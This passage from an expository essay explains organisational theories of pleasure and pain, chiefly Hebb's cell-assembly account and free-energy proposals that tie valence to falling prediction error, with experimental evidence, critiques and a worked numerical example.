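# Pleasure and pain as the building up and breaking down of patterns of brain activity

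## What valence is and what these theories claim about it

Valence, or hedonic tone, is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. According to organisational theories of valence, it depends on how a system's activity is organised, or on how that organisation is changing. The system is nearly always a brain. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have all proposed theories of this kind.

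A dissonant chord can sound harsh at first, become enjoyable after some repetitions, and grow dull after many more. The sound stays the same, so the change must be in the listener. The psychologist Donald Hebb, who used this example in 1949, attributed this to how brain activity is organised. On his account, roughly, the chord is harsh while it disrupts the listener's neural activity, pleasant while a new pattern is forming in response to it, and dull once the pattern is complete.

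The chord is better as an illustration than as evidence, because real listeners follow this course less neatly. In *Cultural familiarity and musical expertise impact the pleasantness of consonance/dissonance*, listeners rated three- and four-note chords as less pleasant the less familiar they were, but this did not hold for two-note intervals. *Making the unfamiliar familiar* (2022) reports two experiments with chords from the Bohlen-Pierce system, which lies outside the traditional Western scale, in which brief exposure raised the ratings of only the more unpleasant chords. As for dullness, *Changing the Tune* cites earlier work in which liking for a piece peaked after two or eight hearings, depending on the music and on what listeners attended to, and later turned to disliking. But in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde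 (2017) played people 40 pieces, 28 times each over about four weeks, and liking rose throughout for both simple and complex music.

### Valence and the rest of an experience

In *Valence*, the philosopher Barlassina lists orgasms, happiness and elation among the experiences that feel good, and pain, fear and misery among those that feel bad. The word "pleasure" can cover just as wide a range, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) it includes joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment as well as the pleasures of touch and taste.

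These states do not obviously have anything in common. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, describe a long-standing objection that someone who compares the pleasures of a caress, chocolate ice cream and the smell of a rose will find no single felt quality common to them. Barlassina still takes seriously the idea that valence is one thing, for three reasons from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. A single brain network seems to respond to both sex and money. Paracetamol affects social pain as well as bodily pain. And people can weigh the pleasure of a meal against the pleasure of a book, which would be hard without some common measure. An organisational theorist can also reply that two patterns of brain activity could share a feature that introspection cannot pick out.

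Valence is also only one part of what an experience is like, and this distinction matters most for pain. A burn on the hand has a place, a quality (burning rather than stabbing) and an intensity, and it is also unpleasant. Aydede (2023), in *Pain and Pleasure*, assigns place, quality, intensity and timing to a sensory component of pain, and the hurting, with its push to do something about the injury, to an affective one. The two components can occur separately. Bain and Brady point out that severe itches and the taste of rotten meat are unpleasant without being pains. People with pain asymbolia, a condition that follows certain kinds of brain damage, report pains that they do not seem to mind. The standard scientific definition makes unpleasantness part of pain, so on a strict reading these people are not in pain at all, but that is mostly a question about how to use the word "pain".

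Researchers can measure the two components separately. In *Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional‐Motivational and Sensory‐Discriminative Pain Responses*, Flury, Löffler and colleagues (2025) had volunteers rate heat on the hand once for intensity and once for pleasantness, on a scale from −100 (extremely unpleasant) to +100 (extremely pleasant). They note that more intense pain is usually more unpleasant, but that many people enjoy a painful massage or a hot chilli. Their attempt to separate the components through training had limited success. Paying participants to avoid the heat made them quicker to avoid it but did not change either rating.

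Hypnotic suggestion worked better. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), it changed how unpleasant a painful stimulus felt without changing its perceived intensity. Activity changed in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals from the body. In a follow-up, *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, suggestions that changed the perceived intensity altered activity in the primary somatosensory cortex.

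An organisational theory of valence therefore has to explain why a burn is unpleasant, but not why it feels hot or seems to be in the hand. It also has to cover more than sensation, including most of grief and joy. Aydede imagines a strawberry farmer, tired of strawberries, who bites into one and is delighted because the taste means that the crop is ready early.

### Level theories and change theories

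Suppose we could measure the degree of organisation in a brain at each moment, and call that degree *O*. In a level theory, valence, *V*, depends on the current value of *O*, so *V* = *f*(*O*). In a change theory, *V* depends on how fast *O* is rising or falling, so *V* = *g*(d*O*/d*t*). Gains in *O* then feel good, losses feel bad, and *V* is near zero while *O* holds steady.

If two people's brains are equally organised at noon, but one is becoming more organised and the other less, a level theory predicts that both people feel the same. On a change theory, the first feels good and the second feels bad. If someone's brain stays highly organised all afternoon, the simplest level theory predicts that they feel good the whole time, while on a change theory the good feeling ends when the brain stops becoming more organised.

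The dull chord seems to support change theories, since organisation should be greatest just when the pleasure has gone. But a level theory can explain the chord equally well if pleasure peaks at a middling value of *O*, between chaos and monotony. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to test the listener twice at the same middling level, once while the listener is learning the chord and once while forgetting it. The chord should be equally pleasant both times if pleasure depends on the level, but pleasant only during the learning if it depends on change.

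Several existing accounts are change theories or resemble them. Balduzzi's *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) lists proposals that identify valence with the rate of progress toward goals, the rate at which prediction error (the gap between a system's expected and actual input) falls, or the shrinking of a bodily deficit such as hunger. Balduzzi's own proposal concerns how responsive a system is. These quantities differ, and they may not all be kinds of organisation. A hungry animal could presumably make up its energy deficit without its brain activity becoming more orderly. Theorists have to specify which quantity they mean before anyone can test their theories.

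Mixed feelings are hard for the simplest theories of either kind to explain, because they put pleasure and displeasure on a single dimension, as Aydede does. A single quantity cannot rise and fall at the same time. Bain and Brady leave open whether the two are separate dimensions, and mention people who enjoy curries so spicy that they hurt. A change theorist might say that organisation is growing in one part of the brain's activity while it breaks down in another, or that the two feelings alternate too quickly to notice.

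### Covariation, explanation and identity

"Valence depends on organisation" can mean at least three things. The covariation claim is that organisation and valence vary together. The explanatory claim is that an experience feels good or bad because of the organisation. The identity claim is that valence is nothing but a certain kind of organisation, just as water is H₂O. Barlassina uses water to make a similar point, that asking what it consists of is different from asking what brings it about.

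Recordings and ratings could support the covariation claim if researchers chose a measure of organisation in advance and then found that valence tracks it across chords, meals, burns and good news. Without an independent measure chosen in advance, a change theorist can explain opposite results. The theorist can say that Madison and Schiölde's listeners never tired of the music because their brains were still learning it, and that other listeners tire of a piece after eight hearings because their brains have finished learning it.

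Even a good correlation might arise because pleasure makes brain activity more orderly, or because some third thing, perhaps alertness, raises both. To test the explanatory claim, experimenters would have to change the organisation of brain activity, hold the stimulus and the person's alertness steady, and see whether valence changes too. The hypnosis experiments are good evidence that activity in the anterior cingulate goes with unpleasantness in particular. They are only a partial test, though, because the experimenters used suggestion to change the unpleasantness and then looked at the brain, without changing its activity directly. An explanation should also cover the disruptions that nobody feels. Balduzzi points out that general anaesthesia reduces the brain's responsiveness further and faster than almost anything else and does not feel terrible, and that a stroke can destroy a large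 region of cortex without pain.

No experiment could by itself establish the identity claim. Even if valence tracked organisation perfectly and every intervention came out as predicted, the results would be compatible with property dualism, the view that experiences have properties distinct from physical ones, with laws of nature linking the two. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains that physicalists need the stronger claim that no possible world has the same physical facts but different experiences. The case for identity therefore has to rest partly on argument about whether organisation accounts for what people already know about valence, such as its two directions, its degrees and its pull on behaviour, and whether anything is left unexplained. The identity claim is also the easiest to disprove. One clear case of the right organisation without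 pleasure, or of pleasure without the organisation, would refute it, whereas covariation could survive as a rule with exceptions. A theorist who identifies valence with a rate of change is making the identity claim, and needs much more than a correlation to support it.

### Functionalism and substrate

Whether an organisational theory applies only to brains depends on whether one accepts functionalism, the view that what a mental state does in a system makes it the state it is, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is whichever state tends to be caused by injury and tends to cause a belief that the body is damaged, a wish for the state to end, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. The firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, might play this role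 in humans, while some quite different state might play it in a Martian with a silicon body. A functionalist would say the Martian is in pain too.

Philosophers say in such cases that different physical states realise the same mental state. A process's substrate is the material it runs in, such as neurons or silicon chips. The older rival to functionalism equates each type of mental state with a type of neural state, which seems to rule out pain in anything whose brain is unlike a human one. The identity claim about valence does not require this view, because a functionalist can also make the claim by equating valence with a pattern of causes and effects that several substrates could realise. Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating evidence that several substrates could realise a pattern as evidence that all of them could. For example, a laptop and a person with index cards can sort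 a list by the same method, but it does not follow that any material could do so.

On a functionalist reading of an organisational theory, pleasure and pain depend on the pattern of causal relations, regardless of the material. If silicon parts stood in the same causal relations as a person's neurons, and those relations were building up or breaking down in the same way, the silicon system would feel the same pleasure or pain. On a physical reading, the pattern has to exist in the physical activity itself. A computer that simulates a brain holds numbers describing the brain's pattern, but the currents in its chips may form a different pattern, and any feeling would depend on the currents. A machine without neurons would still feel pleasure or pain if its own currents had the required organisation.

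Chandaria and colleagues compare a simulated hurricane, which doesn't get anyone wet because a hurricane is made of water and wind, with a simulated calculator, which really does add. The comparisons can't settle whether a simulation could have valence, because the dispute is about which of the two valence resembles. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that it is more like the hurricane, because consciousness depends on actual physical dynamics, whereas computation is a description that an observer applies to a physical system. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues instead that a physical system with the right causal organisation could be conscious whatever its substrate. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the functionalist paper also denies that a film of a brain is conscious, and requires the organisation to be present in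 the system's actual causes and effects, where intervening on the parts would reveal it. Much of the remaining disagreement is over how much physical detail belongs to the pattern.

### The theories in outline

Hebb held that pleasure is growth in the organisation of brain activity and pain is the disruption of that organisation. Several predictive-brain theories tie valence to how fast prediction error is falling, in some versions relative to the expected rate. The symmetry theory, a level theory, ties valence to how symmetrical or harmonious a brain state is. Balduzzi holds that valence is a system's movement toward or away from breakdown, to the extent that its internal signals register it.

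Rival theories explain valence differently. The neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge, whom Aydede quotes, trace pleasure and displeasure to "dedicated networks of hedonic hotspots and coldspots" in the brain. Evaluativists hold that an experience is unpleasant because it represents something as bad. Imperativists hold that it is unpleasant because its content is a command, such as to protect an injured ankle or to have less of the experience itself.

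## Hebb: pleasure as growing organisation, pain as disruption

Donald Hebb published his theory of pleasure and pain in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), a book mainly about perception, learning and thought. He wanted to explain how brain activity can continue for a while without the senses driving it, as it seems to when somebody is thinking. He linked pleasure to the growth of a train of thought and pain to its disruption. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, traces Hebb's model of a train of thought, the phase sequence, to an earlier paper in which Hebb described fear as a disruption of the sequence. He had not yet developed the cell assembly, the smaller unit from which he later built the phase sequence.

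### From synapses to trains of thought

Hebb began by assuming that if one nerve cell, A, repeatedly helps to fire another, B, some growth or chemical change in one or both cells makes A better at firing B. He guessed that the knobs at the synapse, the junction between the two cells, grow and enlarge the area of contact. The assumption was old, as Hebb himself said in a 1977 letter quoted by Brown, but what he built on it was more original.

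Suppose an animal often looks at the same corner of a triangle. The sight excites many cells scattered beyond the primary visual cortex. Some of these cells happen to be connected, and their connections strengthen each time they fire together. Eventually the cells form closed paths, so activity can keep circulating among them after the animal looks away. Hebb called such a group a cell assembly. He pictured it as an irregular three-dimensional lattice, with so many alternative paths that losing a few would not stop the activity. He thought it could stay active for about half a second, which was also the best estimate he knew of how long a single perception lasts.

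Hebb argued that assemblies form slowly, based partly on evidence from people born blind with cataracts who gained their sight through surgery. At first they had to count corners to tell a triangle from a square, and they learned only later to recognise the shapes at a glance.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the assemblies for the three corners of the triangle. Because they are often active close together in time, another assembly, *t*, develops for the triangle as a whole. Looking at the triangle then produces a phase sequence, which is a train of activity such as *a–b–t–a–c–t* in which each assembly helps to arouse the next. Usually the previous assembly and the senses both contribute to each step, and Hebb called it expectancy when the assembly's contribution comes first. A longer sequence that depends less on the senses is a train of thought.

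All of this depends on timing. A cell takes part in an assembly only while it fires at the right moments, and it may belong to different assemblies at different times. When Hebb wrote of organisation in the waking brain, he meant this coordination in time, not all the cells firing together. He thought such mass synchrony was typical of sleep and early infancy, and he treated it as a separate, "intrinsic" kind of organisation. Anything that upsets the timing enough will break up an assembly or divert the sequence.

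Hebb's network could not have worked as he described it. Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, contrasted it with a nuclear reactor, where each neutron causes slightly fewer new fissions as the number of neutrons rises, which steadies the reaction. In Hebb's network the firing cells excite one another, so a small rise in activity leads to a larger one until every cell is firing as fast as it can. The network would have only two stable levels, "full on" and "full off". Milner proposed adding cells that inhibit their neighbours. If each cell could fire ten others, activity would spread until inhibition blocked nine impulses in ten, and then level off.

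Brown finds it strange that Hebb left out inhibition, because Hebb had written about it at length in his master's thesis and a 1934 essay. Hebb later said that he had been afraid to postulate it. Milner kept Hebb's psychological account of cell assemblies and phase sequences, so the faults in Hebb's network do not refute the theory of pleasure and pain. But the theory lacks a detailed physical definition of organisation, which would have to include the balance between excitation and inhibition.

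### Fear and anger

Hebb used the term "emotional disturbance" for violent and unpleasant emotions such as fear and rage, and for milder anxiety and irritability. He proposed that in all of them something disrupts the timing of activity across the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays sensory signals. Much of his evidence came from chimpanzees at the Yerkes laboratories in Florida.

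One cause of disruption is conflict. A young chimpanzee might be calm with either of two attendants, yet become violently upset when one put on the other's coat. The face and the coat were both familiar, so Hebb inferred that they aroused phase sequences that interfered with each other. Another cause is a lack of expected input, as in the fear of darkness or solitude. Donald Ramsdell, who had noticed emotional changes in deafened veterans, blocked airborne sound from his own ears for three days. He became irritable and wanted either to withdraw from situations or to "charge" into them. The cause can also be chemical. Hunger or a shortage of oxygen alters the firing of some cells more than others, which disrupts their timing.

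These fears seem to depend on earlier experience. Chimpanzees that have met few people begin to fear strangers at about four months. But when chimpanzees raised in darkness came into the light at an age when this fear is normally strongest, neither friends nor strangers disturbed them. They began to fear strangers only after they had spent some time learning to see. Similarly, a model of a detached head terrified some adult chimpanzees but did not disturb young infants.

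So these fears require earlier learning, even though nobody has taught the animal to be afraid. This makes sense if fear disrupts an organised sequence, because the sequence has to exist before it can be disrupted. But the observations fit equally well if the animal has learned what to expect and dislikes surprises, whatever happens to the timing of its neurons. Hebb admitted that his model of neurons did not strictly imply that a conflict between two sequences would cause widespread disruption. He proposed the idea because it accounted for causes as different as a borrowed coat and hunger.

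### Pain as a disruptive event

Hebb thought of pain as a more local disturbance of the same sort. He classed it as "a disruptive somesthetic event", where "somesthetic" refers to bodily senses such as touch and temperature. He placed the disruption in the upper brain stem or the cortex. An injury that produces only a well-coordinated spinal reflex is not yet painful, and a disturbance that spreads through the whole brain is emotion rather than pain.

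Hebb noted that in most of the senses, animals avoid stimuli above a certain intensity, so pain is not unique on this account. He suggested that pain seems special because its threshold for avoidance is so low, and because people can cover their ears to block a noise but have no similar way to block the pain of an injury.

Hebb objected to both of the theories of pain current at the time. According to the first, pain occurs when a stimulus overloads the ordinary receptors for heat, cold or pressure. Hebb replied that some spots on the skin hurt when touched weakly, while much stronger stimulation elsewhere is painless. Pain also seems to depend mainly on C-fibres, which conduct slowly and deliver relatively few impulses. According to the second theory, pain is a separate sense with its own receptors and pathways. Hebb pointed out that weak or brief stimulation of those receptors is painless,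 and that nobody had found an area of cortex specialised for pain.

His own proposal combined the two. C-fibres have a special role only because their slow impulses are unusually good at setting off sudden, massive discharges in the thalamus or cortex. Pain is the disruption that these discharges cause in other activity. The same impulses can be harmless if they arrive as part of a larger pattern that the brain already handles in an organised way.

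Hebb found support for this in the neurologist Henry Head's studies of skin sensation. Water at 45 °C was painful when it touched only the tip of the penis, but the pain disappeared when more of the penis was immersed. Hebb also drew on experiments in which Pavlov cut or burned a dog's skin and then regularly fed it. The dog's distress gradually gave way to the responses of an animal about to eat, but the distress returned at once when the experimenter cut or burned a new patch of skin. In another experiment, rats that got a shock with every bite of food ate voraciously. Hebb concluded that the stimulus was no longer disruptive because it had become part of an organised activity.

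The animal experiments are weaker evidence than Head's because they recorded only behaviour. Pavlov's dog may have stopped feeling pain, or it may have felt the burn as before and wanted the food more.

Another explanation of Head's result is that the additional signals from warmth and touch inhibit pain signals. Hebb rejected this because a healthy tooth contains pain fibres but may never have hurt, and he doubted that inhibition could work so reliably for a lifetime. Later research weakened his objection. *Building a “Cross-Roads Discipline” at McGill University* (Oosenbrug, 2020) names Ronald Melzack among the students of Hebb who changed their fields. In 1965 Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall proposed that signals from touch fibres can reduce the transmission of pain signals in the spinal cord. Later work changed many details of their circuit but left no serious doubt that the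 spinal cord inhibits pain signals. Head's observation therefore no longer favours Hebb's theory in particular.

### Pain from too little input

Hebb's boldest argument was that pain often follows a loss of sensory input, which would be very odd if pain came from too many signals from the body. Amputees feel pain in limbs they no longer have. Damage to a nerve, or anywhere along the pathway that carries body sensation to the thalamus, can leave a person less sensitive but in severe pain. Patients with lesions of the thalamus may need a stronger stimulus to feel any pain, but the pain they then feel is extreme. Neuralgia, pain along the course of a nerve, often persists after a doctor has injected the nerve to deaden it.

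He explained it by supposing that the steady, varied stream of signals from ordinary sensation controls the brain's cells by making them fire at different times. When the stream weakens, cells in the thalamus build up to spontaneous firing, more or less in unison, and send large jolts to the areas connected with them. These jolts would disrupt brain activity in the same way as the discharges that C-fibres set off in a healthy person.

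Pain specialists now classify most of these cases as neuropathic pain, which results from damage or disease in the body-sense system. Part of the explanation is that injured fibres often start firing by themselves, both at the injury and near their cell bodies beside the spinal cord. Local anaesthetic in the right place can temporarily stop phantom limb pain in many amputees, which suggests that stray signals from the damaged nerves help to keep it going. Hebb dismissed this explanation because he could not see why fibres in a neuroma, the tangle of regrowing nerve in a stump, should be more irritable than fibres in an intact limb, and he thought it improbable that disease could make a fibre more effective.

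Other parts of the modern explanation are closer to Hebb's. After a nerve injury, cells in the spinal cord can become over-responsive and lose some of the inhibition that normally restrains them. The causes of pain after a stroke in the thalamus are still disputed, but one long-standing idea is that the damage releases other cells from control. Researchers have recorded bursts of firing in the thalamus in people with neuropathic pain, but similar bursts occur in people without pain, so their importance is uncertain. Researchers also disagree about how much the brain's map of the body changes after an amputation, and whether any such change causes phantom limb pain.

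One prediction from Hebb's detailed version has turned out to be wrong. He suggested that a partial loss of input is worse than a total one, because the over-responsive cells still receive occasional signals that trigger them. Total loss should therefore abolish pain. But when an accident tears the arm's nerve roots out of the spinal cord, severe pain in the numb arm is common, even though no signals from the arm can get through by that route. An earlier passage in Hebb's book, where he allowed that the absence of input alone could cause pain, fits these patients better.

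Hebb's general idea that lost input can leave cells in the central nervous system overactive has therefore held up fairly well. These cases give little support to his further claim that this activity hurts *because* it disrupts organised activity elsewhere, since overactive cells in the pathways that normally signal injury could cause pain without disorganising anything.

Hebb called this hypothesis incomplete and said it did not specify what kind of disturbance constitutes pain. He knew that sensory loss is often painless, and gave the example of syringomyelia, a disease that destroys tissue inside the spinal cord (though many people who have it are in pain). He was mainly trying to explain how injury affects learning and behaviour, rather than conscious pain. He set aside "pleasant pain", remarking that it may resemble the thrill of mild fear.

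### Pleasure as growth

Hebb arrived at his account of pleasure by trying to explain boredom. A detective story keeps a reader awake one evening but puts the same reader to sleep a day later, even though the words and the lighting are the same. Repetition normally strengthens a response, so he needed to explain why it weakens this one.

Tired neurons seemed unlikely to be the cause. A speaker says "the" hundreds of times without trouble, and the words of a reread novel look dull but not strange. Hebb cited an experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, in which a person wrote one word over and over until he found the task intolerable and refused to go on. The experimenter agreed to stop, then casually asked him to write the word on the back of a sheet to identify it, and he did so easily. The assemblies needed for writing the word were evidently still working, so Hebb concluded that the fatigue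 lay in how assemblies followed one another.

His explanation was that a phase sequence changes the synapses along its path, which opens up short cuts. The first time through, a sequence might begin *A–B–A–C–B–D–E–F* and reach *H* only after several more steps. Later it may run *A–B–D–H*. When someone picks up a novel they read last week, the title and opening paragraphs are enough to set off the whole story in this abbreviated form, and the sequence gets far ahead of the page. Many of its assemblies have just fired and cannot immediately fire again, so the printed words no longer work together with the reader's expectations. The sequence soon ends, and something less well organised takes its place.

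The short cuts fade if nothing renews them. After some months *D* may no longer arouse *H* without *E*, *F* and *G*, and the reader can enjoy the book again. Hebb suggested that a night's sleep may serve partly to let the previous day's connections decay.

Hebb therefore defined pleasure as "a directed growth or development in cerebral organization", rather than as activity in particular brain structures or a particular pattern of organisation. On this definition, pleasure must be temporary, because growth ends when the pattern is complete. Growth can occur when the brain settles a conflict, recovers from the beginnings of disorganisation, or combines its cell assemblies in a new way. A stimulus is pleasant if it contributes to the development under way, or if it is the fading of something that was interfering, as in the relief when a loud noise dies down.

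On the same account, the dissonant chord pleases listeners while they are forming new assemblies or modifying old ones and some conflict remains, and it bores them once the phase sequence runs unobstructed. Hebb thought that chess, ghost stories and dangerous sports please people in much the same way, by supplying limited difficulty or fright. People are therefore drawn to things that are only partly new, because something totally unfamiliar arouses no phase sequence that could develop.

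Hebb argued that falling asleep is pleasant, even though waking thought is breaking down, because the brain is moving into the synchronous organisation of sleep. Whatever helps this process is also pleasant, so a drowsy person welcomes quiet and darkness. In the morning the process reverses, and the same person enjoys sights and sounds that support waking thought, unless they come too early. This is an ingenious explanation of why a stimulus can be pleasant at one hour and unpleasant at another, but it makes the theory considerably less precise. If building up a train of thought and letting it dissolve into sleep both count as growth in organisation, one needs to know in advance which kind is growing, and Hebb gave no way of measuring either.

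Hebb anticipated other exceptions. He supposed that small children demand the same story night after night because their sequences are not yet firm enough to short-circuit, and that workers tolerate repetitive jobs for years because they daydream. The explanation for children can be tested, since it implies that a child should tire of a story at about the time she can recite it. Many parents would say that she instead starts correcting their mistakes and asking for the story again.

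### Why pleasure and pain are not exact opposites

Hebb did not quite say that pleasure is an increase in organisation and pain a decrease, and his theory works less well if read that way.

Hebb assigns pain to the body senses, but he thinks pleasure has no particular location and can come from a chess problem as easily as from a warm bath. The nearest opposite of pleasure in his scheme is emotional disturbance, the general disruption found in fear and rage. It is not an exact opposite, because pleasure requires some conflict, a disruption small enough for the brain to overcome.

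Forgetting shows that losing organisation is not enough to cause displeasure. When the short cuts formed by reading last week's novel decay, the reader's brain loses some organisation, but this does not hurt, and Hebb thought it makes future enjoyment possible. The theory therefore involves both the organisation of synapses, which builds up through learning and fades with disuse, and the organisation of current brain activity, which pain and fear disrupt. Pleasure involves both kinds, since activity is developing and synapses are changing along its path.

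A change theorist who follows Hebb has to use *O*, the degree of organisation, to describe current brain activity, not everything the brain has learned. But a toothache can last all day, and a brain that steadily lost organisation all day would run out of it. Hebb could reply that the tooth keeps interrupting activity that keeps recovering, so there is continual disruption without much net loss. This seems the most natural reading of "disruptive event", but then unpleasantness depends on interference and not simply on the sign of d*O*/d*t*. Chronic pain that settles into a stable pattern would be even harder to explain.

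### Removing the "little man"

Hebb also wanted to get rid of what he called the "little man inside the skull", who receives signals from the nerves, approves of some and disapproves of others, and steers behaviour to match. Many explanations of pleasure implicitly rely on such a figure. For example, if we say that an animal seeks food because food produces a signal that the brain finds good, we still have to explain what it means for the brain to find a signal good.

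In Hebb's theory, an animal continues some activities and avoids others because of how phase sequences persist in its brain, without a separate process that judges the activities good or bad. A phase sequence that is still developing persists, so the animal continues the activity that supports it. A completed sequence runs off quickly and gives way to another. A disrupted sequence becomes less likely to recur, which Hebb attributed to sequences running ahead of events and looping back on themselves. Presumably, when an animal begins to approach a place where it got a shock, the sequence runs ahead to the point where it broke up before and falters, and another course of action takes over.

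Hebb defined motivation in terms of the sequence itself, so the word "directed" in his definition of pleasure doesn't require the little man to choose the direction. The direction of a motivation is the content of the sequence, and its strength is how firmly that content persists.

This account explains curiosity better than bodily needs. Hebb argued that a lack of food at first only upsets the timing of neurons and makes an animal restless, and that the animal must learn to search for food in response. He tested six rats after 24 hours without food, in an enclosure they already knew. Given two minutes with food, they spent an average of 79 seconds eating. They ate for longer with practice, and for less time after a break from testing or when he rearranged the objects around them. So learning does affect how long a hungry rat eats. But the rats ate for most of the two minutes on the first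 test, and the result gives no reason to think that the taste of food is pleasant only because it helps brain activity to develop.

Hebb also proposed that fear and anger start out as the same disturbance, and that animals learn to flee or attack depending on which has ended it in the past. He conceded that this argument was not sufficient and that inborn factors almost certainly affect which response an animal makes.

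Milner took a different view of motivation when he revised the theory. In his model, rewards speed up learning because they arouse the cortex and make cell assemblies fire more. Dangers also arouse the cortex, so arousal alone cannot distinguish pleasure from pain, and Milner said he would need further assumptions to explain how animals learn to avoid things. Meanwhile, James Olds, another of the students Oosenbrug lists, helped discover a "reward centre" in the brain at McGill. The discovery encouraged the view, which Hebb had rejected, that particular brain structures produce pleasure.

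Critics also complained that the theory was vague. Brown reports that Hebb's former supervisor, Karl Lashley, told Hebb it had no value for this reason and declined to co-author the book. Ten years after publication, Hebb himself called the theory vague and acknowledged that cell assemblies were hard to study experimentally. Recording from many neurons at once has since made this easier. Brown notes that such recordings have allowed researchers to study how assemblies combine into phase sequences, though this work has lagged behind work on synapses and assemblies. To test Hebb's account of pleasure, researchers would also need to check whether an animal enjoys itself while a sequence is forming and stops enjoying itself when the sequence is complete.

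### Earlier versions

Hebb was not the first to connect feeling with order or change in the nervous system. In 1873 the German physicist and psychologist Gustav Fechner proposed a general tendency toward stability. *Fechner’s tendency to stability in Freud’s work* (Mattos, 2025) describes this as originally a physical principle. Fechner linked it to feeling in a passage that Sigmund Freud quoted in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920). He suggested that, beyond a certain limit, any process strong enough to be conscious is more pleasant the closer it comes to complete stability. Beyond another limit, it is more unpleasant the further it departs from stability. Between the two limits, it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

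Fechner's "approaches" could mean either being near stability or moving nearer to it, so he might have held a level theory or a change theory. On the first reading he disagrees sharply with Hebb, because a perfectly stable state would be the most pleasant for Fechner, while for Hebb it would be the point at which the chord becomes dull. Freud, who thought Fechner's view essentially agreed with his own, connected pleasure with a fall in the amount of excitation in the mind, and suspected that pleasure depends on how much it falls in a given time. That is a change theory, but one about the quantity of excitation. Hebb's thriller readers seek more excitation, and their pleasure comes from how their brains organise it.

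In the 1920s, the American psychologist Leonard Troland came closer to Hebb's later theory. He tied feeling to the rate at which synapses change in conductance, or how easily they pass signals on. Rising conductance goes with pleasantness and falling conductance with unpleasantness. Hebb later used the same quantity to explain how cell assemblies form. But if Troland's rule applied to the slow weakening of unused synapses, that weakening would be unpleasant, whereas on Hebb's theory it goes unfelt and lets an old story become enjoyable again.

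## Valence as the rate at which prediction error falls

Hebb had no way to measure how organised a train of thought is. Theories of the predictive brain use prediction error, which researchers can at least calculate in a model. Several theorists have proposed that an experience feels good while this error is shrinking and bad while it is growing. Like Hebb's theory, these proposals tie pleasure and pain to change, but the change is in how well brain activity fits its input rather than in how organised the activity is.

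### Prediction error and free energy

Someone who expects a bath at 38 °C and steps into one at 42 °C has a prediction error of 4 °C. *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) describes predictive processing, the theory that everything the brain does serves to reduce such errors. Each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives only what it failed to predict. Lower levels deal with fast changes, such as a flicker of light, and higher levels deal with slower ones, such as changes in who is in the room. The brain can reduce an error by revising the prediction or by acting to change the input, as when the bather adds cold water.

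Free energy extends this idea to cases in which several hidden causes could have produced the same input. Its formula is

*F* = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*|*o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *o* is what the system observes, *s* is the possible causes, and *p* gives probabilities under the system's model of how causes produce observations. The system's current belief about the causes is *q*(*s*), and *p*(*s*|*o*) is the belief Bayes' rule prescribes after observing *o*. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, and is zero only when they match. Theorists call the last term, −ln *p*(*o*), surprise, meaning how improbable the observation was under the model rather than a feeling. Because *D* is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise.

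A brain usually cannot calculate the ideal belief directly. But Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* that free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy, which the brain can calculate. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from what it was before the observation, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation.

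Suppose a householder thinks there is a 10% chance that an old pipe has burst. The kitchen floor has a 90% chance of being wet if the pipe has burst and a 10% chance if it hasn't. The probability of a wet floor is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and its surprise is −ln 0.18, or 1.71. When she first sees the water, she still believes a burst pipe is only 10% likely, though by Bayes' rule she should now believe it is 50% likely. The divergence between these two beliefs is 0.37, so free energy is 1.71 + 0.37 = 2.08. Once she updates her belief to 50%, the divergence disappears and free energy drops to 1.71. To lower it further, she has to change the input, for instance by drying the floor.

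If all the probabilities follow bell curves, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error. Many writers therefore treat the two as interchangeable.

### Joffily and Coricelli's proposal

*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) gives the most explicit version of the theory. It defines valence as the negative rate of change of free energy, *V*(*t*) = −*F*′(*t*). A state is pleasant when free energy is falling, unpleasant when it is rising, and neutral when it is steady, even if it is high.

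They then distinguish emotions by the second derivative, *F*″, or acceleration. Free energy falls faster and faster in hope, and more and more slowly in happiness. It rises faster and faster in fear, and more and more slowly in unhappiness. Relief occurs when free energy stops rising and begins to fall, and disappointment when it stops falling and begins to rise. The following made-up series passes through all six.

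| Time | *F* | Change in *F* | Valence | Change in the rate | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | | | | |
| 1 | 5 | +1 | −1 | | |
| 2 | 7 | +2 | −2 | +1 | fear |
| 3 | 8 | +1 | −1 | −1 | unhappiness |
| 4 | 7 | −1 | +1 | −2 | relief |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | +2 | −1 | hope |
| 6 | 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 | happiness |
| 7 | 5 | +1 | −1 | +2 | disappointment |

Free energy is 7 at both time 2 and time 4, but the system is afraid at time 2 and relieved at time 4. The most pleasant moment is time 5, when free energy is falling fastest, although free energy is lower still at time 6.

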